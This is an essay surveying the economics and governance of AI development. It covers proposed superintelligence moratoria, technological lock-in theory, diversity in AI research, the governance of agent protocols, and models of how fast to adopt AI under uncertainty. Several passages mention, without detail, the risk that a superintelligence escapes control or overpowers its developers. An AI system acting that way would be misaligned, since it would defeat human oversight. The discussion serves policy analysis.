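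This reply assumes that someone can make a superintelligence obey, which MIRI's researchers think unlikely on the present path. It should therefore persuade people who are more optimistic about controlling AI. Those who share the researchers' pessimism must instead weigh some risk of tyranny against a large risk of extinction. Neither argument justifies the surveillance to readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards, which would be worth having whichever view is right.

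### Lost benefits

Advocates of closure say people could keep most of what they want from AI. Existing models would remain available, and the draft agreement makes exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Several signatories of the Statement want to use AI to cure diseases but see no need for superintelligence to do it.

The loss would still be larger than the word "superintelligence" suggests. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit, and hardly anyone calls it superintelligent. The draft would stop companies from training new general-purpose models with even as much computation as one that the public has used since January 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where danger begins and models trained within the limit will improve as methods do. That is a coherent reason for a safety margin,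 but people would give up many ordinary improvements to avoid a system far more advanced than those improvements would produce.

### Lifting a halt

A temporary ban can become permanent if nobody can show that it is time to end it. Barnett and Scher would keep the halt for "as long as we need, be that years, decades, or centuries". Some people expect a short pause to be enough because AI systems could soon do the research needed to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They add that world leaders who prepared for a long halt could still end it early.

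Barnett and Scher suggest more concrete conditions for lifting the moratorium than the Statement's signatories do. These include a field of safety research with a years-long record of solving relevant problems, established agreement that its methods work, and strong controls against misuse. Outsiders could check some of these conditions. But researchers might find it hard to show that their methods work on superintelligence without building something close to it. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of allowing one highly secure international project to continue during the moratorium, which might solve this problem but would concentrate a great deal of power in that project.

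They also want the halt to be harder to undo than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so that a change of government in one country cannot end it. That would also make it harder for a sensible government to leave once the danger had passed. A treaty that expired unless its members renewed it would be less likely to become permanent through neglect, but it would give every impatient government a date on which it could leave.

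## How firmly early choices fix a technology's path

Advocates of early closure and advocates of plural paths both fear lock-in, while Thierer expects people to adjust as they go. Who is right depends partly on how strong lock-in is, which economists have argued about since the 1980s.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that if technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to one that may not be the best. He had worked through the details in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

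Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose when the old machine wears out. Half of them are of type R, who prefer A to begin with, and half are of type S, who prefer B. Each earlier adopter of a technology makes it worth 0.5 more to the next person, perhaps because manufacturers have learnt to build it better. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the values are:

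| | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R | 10 + 0.5*a* | 7 + 0.5*b* |
| Type S | 7 + 0.5*a* | 10 + 0.5*b* |

At first everyone follows their own preference. A type S adopter chooses A over B when 7 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, which happens when A leads by more than six adopters. The six comes from dividing the initial gap in preference, 3, by the gain per adopter, 0.5. Once A leads by seven, both types choose A and its lead grows with every sale, so nobody buys B again. If B leads by seven, nobody buys A again.

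Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to be type R, which raises A's lead by one, or type S, which lowers it by one. One technology will eventually get seven ahead, on average after 7 × 7 = 49 adopters. Each starts with a 50 per cent chance of taking the whole market. If the first three adopters are all type R, which happens one time in eight, A's chance rises to 10/14, or about 71 per cent. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would win, but could not predict which one.

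The model also illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established. A government that wants to keep B in use needs a larger subsidy if it waits while A's lead grows. When A is seven ahead, a type S buyer values it at only 0.5 more than B, so a subsidy just above 0.5 would win that buyer back. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 47 for a type S buyer and 53 for a type R buyer.

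In this version neither technology is better overall, because a win for A pleases one type of adopter and disappoints the other. To show that lock-in can leave everyone worse off, Arthur needed a different example, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*. In this example, everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 0.1 with each sale, while B starts at only 4 but gains 0.3. The first adopter sensibly chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19, but B would be worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead.

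### Where the model stops working

Arthur assumes that adopters cannot wait, that they care only about how many people have already chosen each technology, and that nobody owns either one. He also assumes that each technology keeps gaining value as more people adopt it. If those gains stopped after each technology's fifth adopter, A would never be worth more than 9.5 to a type S buyer, who could always get at least 10 from B, so both technologies would survive. Arthur accepts that this can happen. Cotton manufacturers, for instance, used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton.

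Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites, which leaves room for other sources of electricity. In such cases Arthur's model predicts a stable mixture, whatever happened early on. In other cases, foresight can make lock-in worse. Arthur found in his 1989 article that rational expectations about other people's choices can have this effect, since people who expect a technology to become the standard have an additional reason to buy it.

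The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object most strongly to the assumption that nobody owns the technologies. In the example where everyone would be better off with B, B's owner could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. A is worth 10 while nobody has adopted it, and B reaches that value after 20 sales. The owner would have to give the first buyer a discount of just over 6 and each later buyer slightly less than the one before, or about 63 in total. That would be a good investment if many more buyers were coming.

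This objection is strong when a technology has an owner who can see its potential and raise the money. It is much weaker for something like apomixis, because a company could not easily recover early losses from farmers who copied their own seed.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous supposed case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in 1985. In Puffert's account of David's argument, the designers chose the layout partly to keep the keys of an early typewriter from jamming, and that typewriter soon went out of use. But typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch-typing first on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines they could find trained typists for, and students learned the keyboard that offices had. August Dvorak's rival layout, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small following.

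David thought the Dvorak layout was much better than QWERTY, and repeated a claim that typists recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. In a 1990 article, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) made the case to a wider audience, comparing the QWERTY story to the myth that Eskimos have hundreds of words for snow.

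With a 4 per cent advantage, Dvorak would save someone who types for four hours a day about ten minutes a day. If retraining took 100 hours (an invented figure), recovering that time would take about 625 working days. Beginners have no old habits to unlearn, and anyone can now select Dvorak in a computer's settings, but beginners rarely choose it either. The efficiency lost by staying with QWERTY is therefore probably small.

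Liebowitz and Margolis had a weaker case against David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did so when touch-typing was spreading. QWERTY may well show that an early accident can settle a standard for more than a century, but it is a poor example of a costly mistake.

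### Reactors and railways

The stakes are much higher in nuclear power. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas for cooling, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water came to dominate despite being considered inferior, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it extensively for submarines. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts this explanation and adds that, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate.

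Cowan convincingly explains why light water got ahead, but it is much harder to show that another design would have been better. No country has built gas-cooled reactors on the same scale with the same amount of research behind them. A rival design can look good on paper because few people have had the chance to discover its faults. Most alleged cases of lock-in have this problem, because once everyone has adopted one technology, there is little evidence about how the others would have turned out.

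Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a clearer example of persistence. According to Puffert, the British engineer George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have preferred a broader one. Trains and track wear out, but each replacement has to fit the equipment still in use. A new line also benefits from matching its neighbours. Changing the gauge would therefore require many companies to rebuild at about the same time, whereas a typist who wants a different keyboard can change alone.

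Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes Dan Bogart's review of Puffert's history of railway gauge. Bogart concludes from the history that railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but that they understood how each adoption of a gauge encouraged others and tried to lock in the one they preferred. He considers the efficiency of the outcome an open question. The history suggests that an owner who understands Arthur's model can use it to rescue a better technology or to make sure that a worse one wins.

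### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, think the debate has suffered because people use "path dependence" for three situations. They illustrate these with VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video recorders. If the formats were equally good, the winner was a matter of chance and the outcome did no harm. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways nobody could have predicted, buyers might regret choosing VHS, but the choice was sensible given what they knew. The outcome was an avoidable mistake only if people could already tell that Beta was better and there was a workable way of getting it.

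Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable mistakes as market failures. They think such mistakes are rare, because people who stand to gain from a better outcome will look for ways to achieve it. They regard staying with an old technology as efficient if switching would cost more than it gained. They also reject the common belief that VHS was the worse format.

This test is a useful check on the assumption that society is trapped with a popular technology. But it can become circular, because if nobody corrects a bad outcome, Liebowitz and Margolis can always infer that correcting it would have cost too much. Puffert replies instead that in the well-known cases, people usually could not foresee how the technologies would develop, and so had no remedy to find. He also notes that a change of standard can make one firm rich and ruin another, which the classification ignores.

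Regret that nobody could have predicted is the most important of the three situations for anyone governing a new technology. The manufacturers who adopted CFCs did not know that the chemicals would damage the ozone layer, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition they made no avoidable mistake. But a government that ignores Collingridge's signs of inflexibility and keeps no alternative in development may be making an avoidable mistake, even if nobody can predict the particular harm.

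The critics' claim is also limited to private markets. *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) reports no empirical support for harmful lock-in in these markets, but says less is known about what happens outside them. Governments played the leading role in developing nuclear reactors, so the criticism largely does not apply to light-water reactors.

The mechanism in Arthur's theory has held up. A small early lead can decide which technology wins, and the result can last for generations when switching requires many people to change together. There is much less historical evidence for the assumption that the winner is usually a bad choice. Someone who alleges harmful lock-in still has to identify a better alternative and show that it would be worth the cost of switching.

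### Whether AI research has narrowed

Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, has several of the features that produce lock-in. It trains artificial neural networks, layers of simple connected units, to find patterns in large amounts of data. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos explain in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2022) that researchers came up with many of its main ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s but could not use them at scale until the 2010s. Graphics chips developed for video games turned out to suit the calculations very well. Early successes then attracted money for more data and better computing infrastructure, which made deep learning more attractive still.

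The history of AI also shows that researchers can leave a dominant path. In the 1950s they mostly tried to program computers with explicit logic, and in the 1980s they built "expert systems" from rules supplied by specialists. Deep learning displaced both approaches, partly because a few researchers had spent decades on backpropagation, a method of adjusting a neural network's connections to reduce its errors, when it seemed to have little practical use. The money now invested in deep learning may make another such change harder.

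Klinger and colleagues wanted to know whether AI researchers were exploring a narrower range of ideas. They downloaded the records of 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020, and picked out those on AI by category and vocabulary. They then ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts. It found 750 topics, and they removed 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

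The analysis used three kinds of diversity measure. Balance measures how evenly papers are spread across topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are but ignores how many papers each has. Rao–Stirling diversity, named partly after Andy Stirling, combines the two. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers, *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*, by the distance between the topics, *dᵢⱼ*, and adds up the results, Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*.

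To see how the measures differ, suppose a research portfolio contains image recognition, translation, speech recognition and automated logic. The first three use similar methods, so any two of them are a distance of 0.2 apart, while automated logic is 0.8 away from each of them.

| Share of papers | Concentration (sum of squared shares) | Weitzman diversity | Rao–Stirling diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
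| Images 40%, translation 40%, logic 20% | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Images 49%, translation 49%, logic 2% | 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Images 40%, translation 40%, speech 20% | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

In the second portfolio, logic has almost disappeared, but Weitzman diversity is unchanged because a few people still work on logic. In the third, speech has replaced logic. The range of methods is much narrower than in the first portfolio, but a measure of balance is unchanged because the papers are just as evenly spread. Only the Rao–Stirling measure falls in both cases.

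In the real data, balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and then mostly levelled off. The results were broadly similar with a different topic model, a different definition of AI research or the same number of papers from each year. The evidence for a decline was weak, but diversity had stopped growing even as the field expanded greatly, reaching 20 per cent of all papers posted on the site by the first half of 2020.

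Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to those with none. About 60 per cent of the company papers had a university author too. In random samples of 1,000 papers, the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while universities did relatively more on medical imaging, epidemics and the ethics of AI. The company papers averaged 26.5 citations, against 13.6 for the others, and a substantial gap remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and year.

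The comparison between individual organisations is less clear. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Companies appeared narrower in all 12 estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, but only three estimates were more than twice their standard error, a rough test of whether a result might be due to chance. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, so company ownership explains at most part of the narrowness.

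The study has other limits, several of which Klinger and colleagues acknowledge. They cannot show that companies caused the stagnation, and companies do not publish all their work. Falling shares can also hide growth, since a topic that goes from 5 per cent of 2,000 papers to 1 per cent of 50,000 has grown from 100 papers to 500. Most importantly for the question of lock-in, a topic is not the same as a technological path. Researchers who apply deep learning to tumours, traffic and translation are working on different topics with the same method, so the rise in diversity after 2012 may partly reflect deep learning spreading to new uses. The data also stop more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe the field before large language models transformed it.

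### Performance and control

Klinger and colleagues worried about narrowing partly because deep learning then had well-known weaknesses. Critics said it coped badly with situations unlike its training data, and many researchers thought it would need help from neglected traditions such as symbolic logic. This view greatly underestimated what deep learning could do. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which it could not have copied from its training data. The expected combination of methods has partly happened, since language models now use ordinary programs and logical proof checkers as tools, but neural networks remain central.

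Another worry was that deep learning would neglect fields with little data, such as education. This worry has eased considerably, because a model trained on a broad range of text can help a teacher without needing a large set of school records. Deep learning still uses a lot of computing power, because companies have used the savings from more efficient methods to train larger models. No one has found an easy way to check the enormous training datasets for private or prejudiced material.

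Critics also called deep learning opaque and warned that malicious users could exploit it. Both problems remain. MIRI worries that model weights are unreadable, and people have misused Grok. Better performance does not remove these problems, and it makes failures more serious because people give more responsibility to more capable systems.

Judged by performance, companies seem to have been right to concentrate on deep learning. But they chose it mostly for its useful results, and the method that produces the most useful results may not be the easiest to understand or correct, so its success doesn't resolve the worry about control. Success also makes deep learning harder to leave, since more businesses depend on it and more engineers know how to use it.

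A good argument against keeping several paths open is that if every leading company builds the same kind of system, safety researchers can concentrate on it too, and what they learn about one model may apply to others. Different kinds of AI might each need their own safety research. A rival method might also prove just as difficult to control once it became equally capable. The case for funding alternatives is therefore that some might be easier to control, and that nobody can find out without developing them further. Public funders could help, although Klinger and colleagues note that public budgets are small next to those of the large technology companies.

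### Tools that work for their users

People who use AI face another kind of lock-in, because the companies that run the surrounding infrastructure can decide which tools are possible. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, study this by comparing four older technologies that were supposed to act for their users: ad blockers, spam filters, recommender systems and automated financial advisers. In several of these cases, a company with an interest in the outcome changed the infrastructure or the rules, whereas in Arthur's model a path closes because of the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

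Early ad blockers relied on EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses that volunteers maintained. Anyone could propose a change, or copy the list and run a different version. A browser extension checked each request a web page made against the list and cancelled those for advertisements. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. Extensions must now give Chrome their filtering rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many they can use. EasyList still exists, but Chrome can no longer run all of it.

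Google said the change would improve security and speed. Those reasons had some merit, because malicious extensions could abuse the old powers, and researchers had found that about 90 per cent of EasyList's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing. But Google sells more advertising than anyone else. It had co-founded the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that decides which ad formats are unacceptable, and from 2019 Chrome enforced the group's standards for all its users. Neither the volunteers nor consumer organisations had a formal role in the group.

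The change did not close the path completely. Firefox kept the old system, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works there without restriction. Developers disagree about how much blocking power Chrome users have lost in practice. An individual can avoid the new rules fairly easily by changing browsers, but the rules still apply to the many people who stay with Chrome.

Volunteer groups such as Spamhaus once published lists of computers that sent spam, and people argued in public about who belonged on them. When spammers began to send mail from large networks of hijacked computers, the big email providers turned to machine learning, using customer data that outsiders could not see. Their filters worked much better, and ordinary users now get far less spam. But small senders often cannot find out why their messages fail to arrive, and the main industry forum restricts its membership and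 does not publish its proceedings.

In this case, results improved as the public lost control, as may also have happened in AI research. Gamba and colleagues do not claim that one required the other. The volunteers lost ground in large part because classifiers improved, and a more open system might have let through more spam. Ad blocking is a more encouraging case, because uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more advertising than Chrome's built-in standards do.

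Users of recommender systems never had comparable power. YouTube, for example, has always controlled the data, the software and the goal of its recommendations. Around 2011 to 2012 it switched from favouring videos that people clicked on to favouring those they watched for longer. This may have reduced misleading titles, and it also suited YouTube's advertising business. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option not based on profiling the user, but early audits found that platforms had implemented such choices only to a limited extent.

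Gamba and colleagues use these cases to derive three conditions under which users can keep challenging how their tools work. Users must be able to judge the results from public information, run alternatives on infrastructure the platform does not control, and contest the rules through a formal procedure. Four cases, mostly from the United States and Europe, cannot establish that all three are necessary. But comparing Chrome with Firefox provides good evidence that infrastructure matters, because the same filter lists and volunteers achieved different results in the two browsers.

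Gamba and colleagues see a similar pattern starting with AI agents. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to outside services, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, but a board drawn from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. User groups have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision about the protocol have no procedure for challenging it.

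The comparison with Chrome is only partly fair. The protocol is openly licensed, so people can run their own agents and services with it, and a shared standard may make it easier to switch AI companies. The greater danger comes from hosting, because most people use an agent that runs on a provider's computers. The provider decides which services the agent may contact, so an open protocol is little help if the provider blocks a competitor.

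Gamba and colleagues propose letting outsiders audit what agents do, giving users representatives in the foundation, and holding providers to a duty like the one financial advisers owe their clients. Such a duty has limits even in finance. In 2025, after the industry objected, the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposal to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to advisers' algorithms. Adding user representatives would probably be the easiest of these changes to make now, while few services depend on the protocol's details and the foundation is still deciding how to govern itself.

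## Whether waiting keeps options or loses them

A government that fears getting stuck on a bad technological path may want to wait before letting anyone take it. But waiting leaves people without technology they need, and some of them will die before it arrives. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile, using decisions about roads and wild land as examples.

### The value of deciding later

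In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered how much of a wild area people should develop now and how much later, when they cannot restore developed land but may learn more about what the area is worth intact. They found that the prospect of learning is a reason to develop less now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

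Suppose people would use a new technology for ten years. In this invented example, the technology is worth 100 over that time if it is benign and −300 if it is harmful, and nobody can withdraw it after release. The chance that it is benign is 0.8, so deploying it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average. Since this is positive, a planner who looked only at the average would go ahead.

If a year of study would show whether the technology is benign or harmful, the planner can wait and deploy it only if it is benign. Waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth, because people get nine years of use instead of ten, so it is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Deploying at once would be equally good only if delay removed 75 per cent of the benefit, since 0.8 × 25 = 20. More generally, waiting is better whenever *pH* is greater than *c*(1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* the size of the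 harm, *B* the benefit and *c* the share of the benefit lost through delay.

If the planner learns nothing during the year, she faces the same gamble with nine years of use left. The gamble's value has fallen by a tenth, to 18, so she should have deployed the technology at once. The difference between 72 and 18 is the option value, which is the value of being able to decide with more knowledge. A pause during which nobody learns anything has no such value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the economists' term "quasi-option value" and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

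The study doesn't have to be very good, however. If it has a chance *s* of detecting harm and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 18 + 54*s*, which exceeds 20 once *s* is above about 4 per cent. The threshold is this low because the possible loss of 300 is so much larger than the loss from a short delay.

Business investors face a similar choice when they can postpone building a factory, and Fisher (1997) compares the two cases in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The result also has exceptions when the choice is how much to invest rather than whether to invest. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one time to another.

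### What the answer depends on

Small changes to the example can reverse its conclusion. Suppose only real use, not study, can show whether the technology is harmful. A planner could then try it in a tenth of the country for the first year. If it turned out benign, she would gain 1 from the trial and 90 from the remaining nine years. If it turned out harmful, that tenth of the country would suffer a tenth of the total harm. The conclusion could also change if she could withdraw the technology everywhere after one bad year.

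| First-year choice | Value if benign (0.8) | Value if harmful (0.2) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy everywhere, with no way back | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, and learn from study | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 90 | −270 | 18 |
| Try it in a tenth of the country, with no way back there | 91 | −30 | 66.8 |
| Deploy everywhere, and withdraw it if harmful | 100 | −30 | 74 |

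Deploying a technology immediately is slightly better than studying it first if people can reverse the deployment. If they can't, and study teaches nothing, a limited trial is far better than either waiting or deploying everywhere. People who agree about how large the stakes are can therefore disagree about delay, because they differ over whether they will learn from laboratory work or from customers, or over whether a trial will stay small.

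These are partly questions of fact, and the answers differ between technologies. Britain's farm-scale evaluations of GM crops were a limited trial of the kind in the table. A school can stop using an AI tutor, though perhaps not easily, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. For a system that might overpower its developers, the option in the fourth row may not be available, because the first trial could be the disaster. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for chatbots.

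The loss from delay can vary just as much. In the example it is a tenth of the benefit, but a patient with a year to live loses the whole benefit of a cure if it is delayed by two years. Winter and Bullock's radical optionality is meant to avoid this loss by letting governments learn while development continues.

### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic case for adopting AI slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of them cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none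 is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in this model that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They say they do this for simplicity, but they consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds *μλη* times the loss it would suffer if a disaster struck and the sector could not switch back. Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back.

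In their numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, *λ* is 5 per cent and *η* is one half, so a sector's chance of getting stuck in a disaster starts at about one in 200 a year. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If productivity grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology and 2 per cent with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If productivity with the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

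Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of a technology's benefit in the distant future, so a year's delay loses a smaller share of the total. At their discount rate of 4 per cent, a year's delay reduces the slower technology's total discounted output by about 1.4 per cent, but the faster one's by only 0.2 per cent. The result holds only when potential damages are large. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

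The figures of 40 and 60 years are poor guides to policy on AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so society loses nothing at first by leaving it alone. With the slower growth rate, adoption should wait about 18 years even in the safest sector, and by then the new technology is only 11 per cent more productive than the old one. Society would lose much more by waiting if the new technology were already a great improvement. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on the assumptions, and that nobody knows the true values of the main parameters.

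Their point about companies is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt AI too early. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors, because a use that is terrible for society can be profitable for the company. The example given is a social media platform that profits from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector but leave the order unchanged. Regulators could correct the order with a different tax for each sector, if they knew enough, or by letting low-risk sectors choose freely while barring high-risk ones from adopting until a set date.

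### Learning through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning and got nearly the opposite advice. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a government chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns anything without some adoption.

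Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 4 per period, and the government values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If it cannot learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But if the government learns from that period whether AI is harmful, and can withdraw it if so, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 on average. The total is 0.43, so the government should adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful.

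If adoption is permanent, the advice is more mixed. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, a government that could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere at once, but one that can learn from use should limit adoption to about 69 per cent in the first period, keeping part of the economy free of AI in case it proves harmful. With a 26 per cent chance of harm, the first government would refuse AI altogether, while the second should adopt it in about 47 per cent of the economy. Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that knowledge arrives without adoption.

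| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From use | Adopt sooner | Adopt more slowly if AI already looked worthwhile; perhaps sooner if it did not |
| In the lab | No change | Adopt more slowly if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

Gans shows that the case for delay needs an additional premise, not that governments should generally hurry. The premise is that researchers can learn about harms without real use, and he thinks it is false for many of the harms that people now worry about. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that can hardly be assessed this way. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how a student uses a chatbot for an hour, but not how teachers and employers will respond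 after every student has one.

Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, but to illustrate irreversibility. They suggest that once students depend on language models, it may be impossible to remove the models even if they turn out to harm learning. Both points are plausible, and together they favour a trial in some schools, long enough to see lasting effects, before the rest have reorganised their teaching. Such a trial would be more informative for the same risk than laboratory tests or immediate release everywhere.

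Gans mostly considers familiar harms, such as lost jobs and weak cybersecurity, and sets catastrophe aside. In his model, a government can also measure damage and respond in the next period, which it could not do if the damage were extinction. His argument is strongest for ordinary uses of existing systems, while Acemoglu and Lensman's is stronger for dangers that testers can find before release.

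Gans also considers how to make learning from use safer. Governments can invest in advance in measures that limit the damage, such as better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. He also suggests a digital library of historical records with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people can later expose AI forgeries of the past. He finds that such measures partly replace rapid adoption as a policy, because there is less reason to hurry to discover a harm if it will be limited. Like Collingridge, he wants alternatives kept in development, so he proposes that public funders support neglected types of AI.

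### Limits that move with the evidence

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a two-stage rule between waiting and release. The regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs an experiment in a restricted setting. If there is an experiment, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. The economists prefer this rule to a tax on expected harm because developers differ in how dangerous they think their products are, and the regulator cannot observe these beliefs.

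Developers also have reasons to withhold what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the scientists and companies best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. A company may keep bad news private if it expects the news to bring restrictions.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) give the most general answer so far in *Technology Speed Limits*, because they allow for learning from both time and use. Some side effects may appear only when many people have used a technology for long enough, so neither a large, short trial nor a small, long one would reveal them. They consider a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it, knows at least as much as the regulator, and cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

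Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a maximum scale that the regulator sets for each date and changes as evidence arrives. Below the limit, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however far its interests differ from society's within the model's assumptions. The regulator only has to stop the company from going too fast, because a company that gains disproportionately from expansion slows down voluntarily only if it sees a serious reason for caution, and society benefits when it does.

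The adaptive limit has another advantage over a fixed deadline. A regulator may be tempted to abandon a strict limit after announcing it, and a company that expects this will plan for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the rules with the best guarantee, only the adaptive limit never gives the regulator a reason to change course midway. The limit may still tighten or loosen a great deal, because the rule responds to evidence. They also extend the result to cases where slower growth gives researchers time to make the technology safer, as well as to find out whether it is dangerous.

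The proof covers one company under one regulator, and it requires a sensible way to measure scale. For AI, this might be computing power, the number of users or the tasks that a model may perform, and the choice of measure would affect what the company is allowed to do. The regulator also has to decide how much risk to accept at each step. The result is still useful because people often confuse whether a technology will ever be safe at full scale with how quickly a company should be allowed to approach that scale. A government can limit the pace without knowing today whether full scale will ever be safe.

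### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, well known for his writing on the danger of human extinction, argues against a long wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and may die during it, but will certainly die without treatment. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

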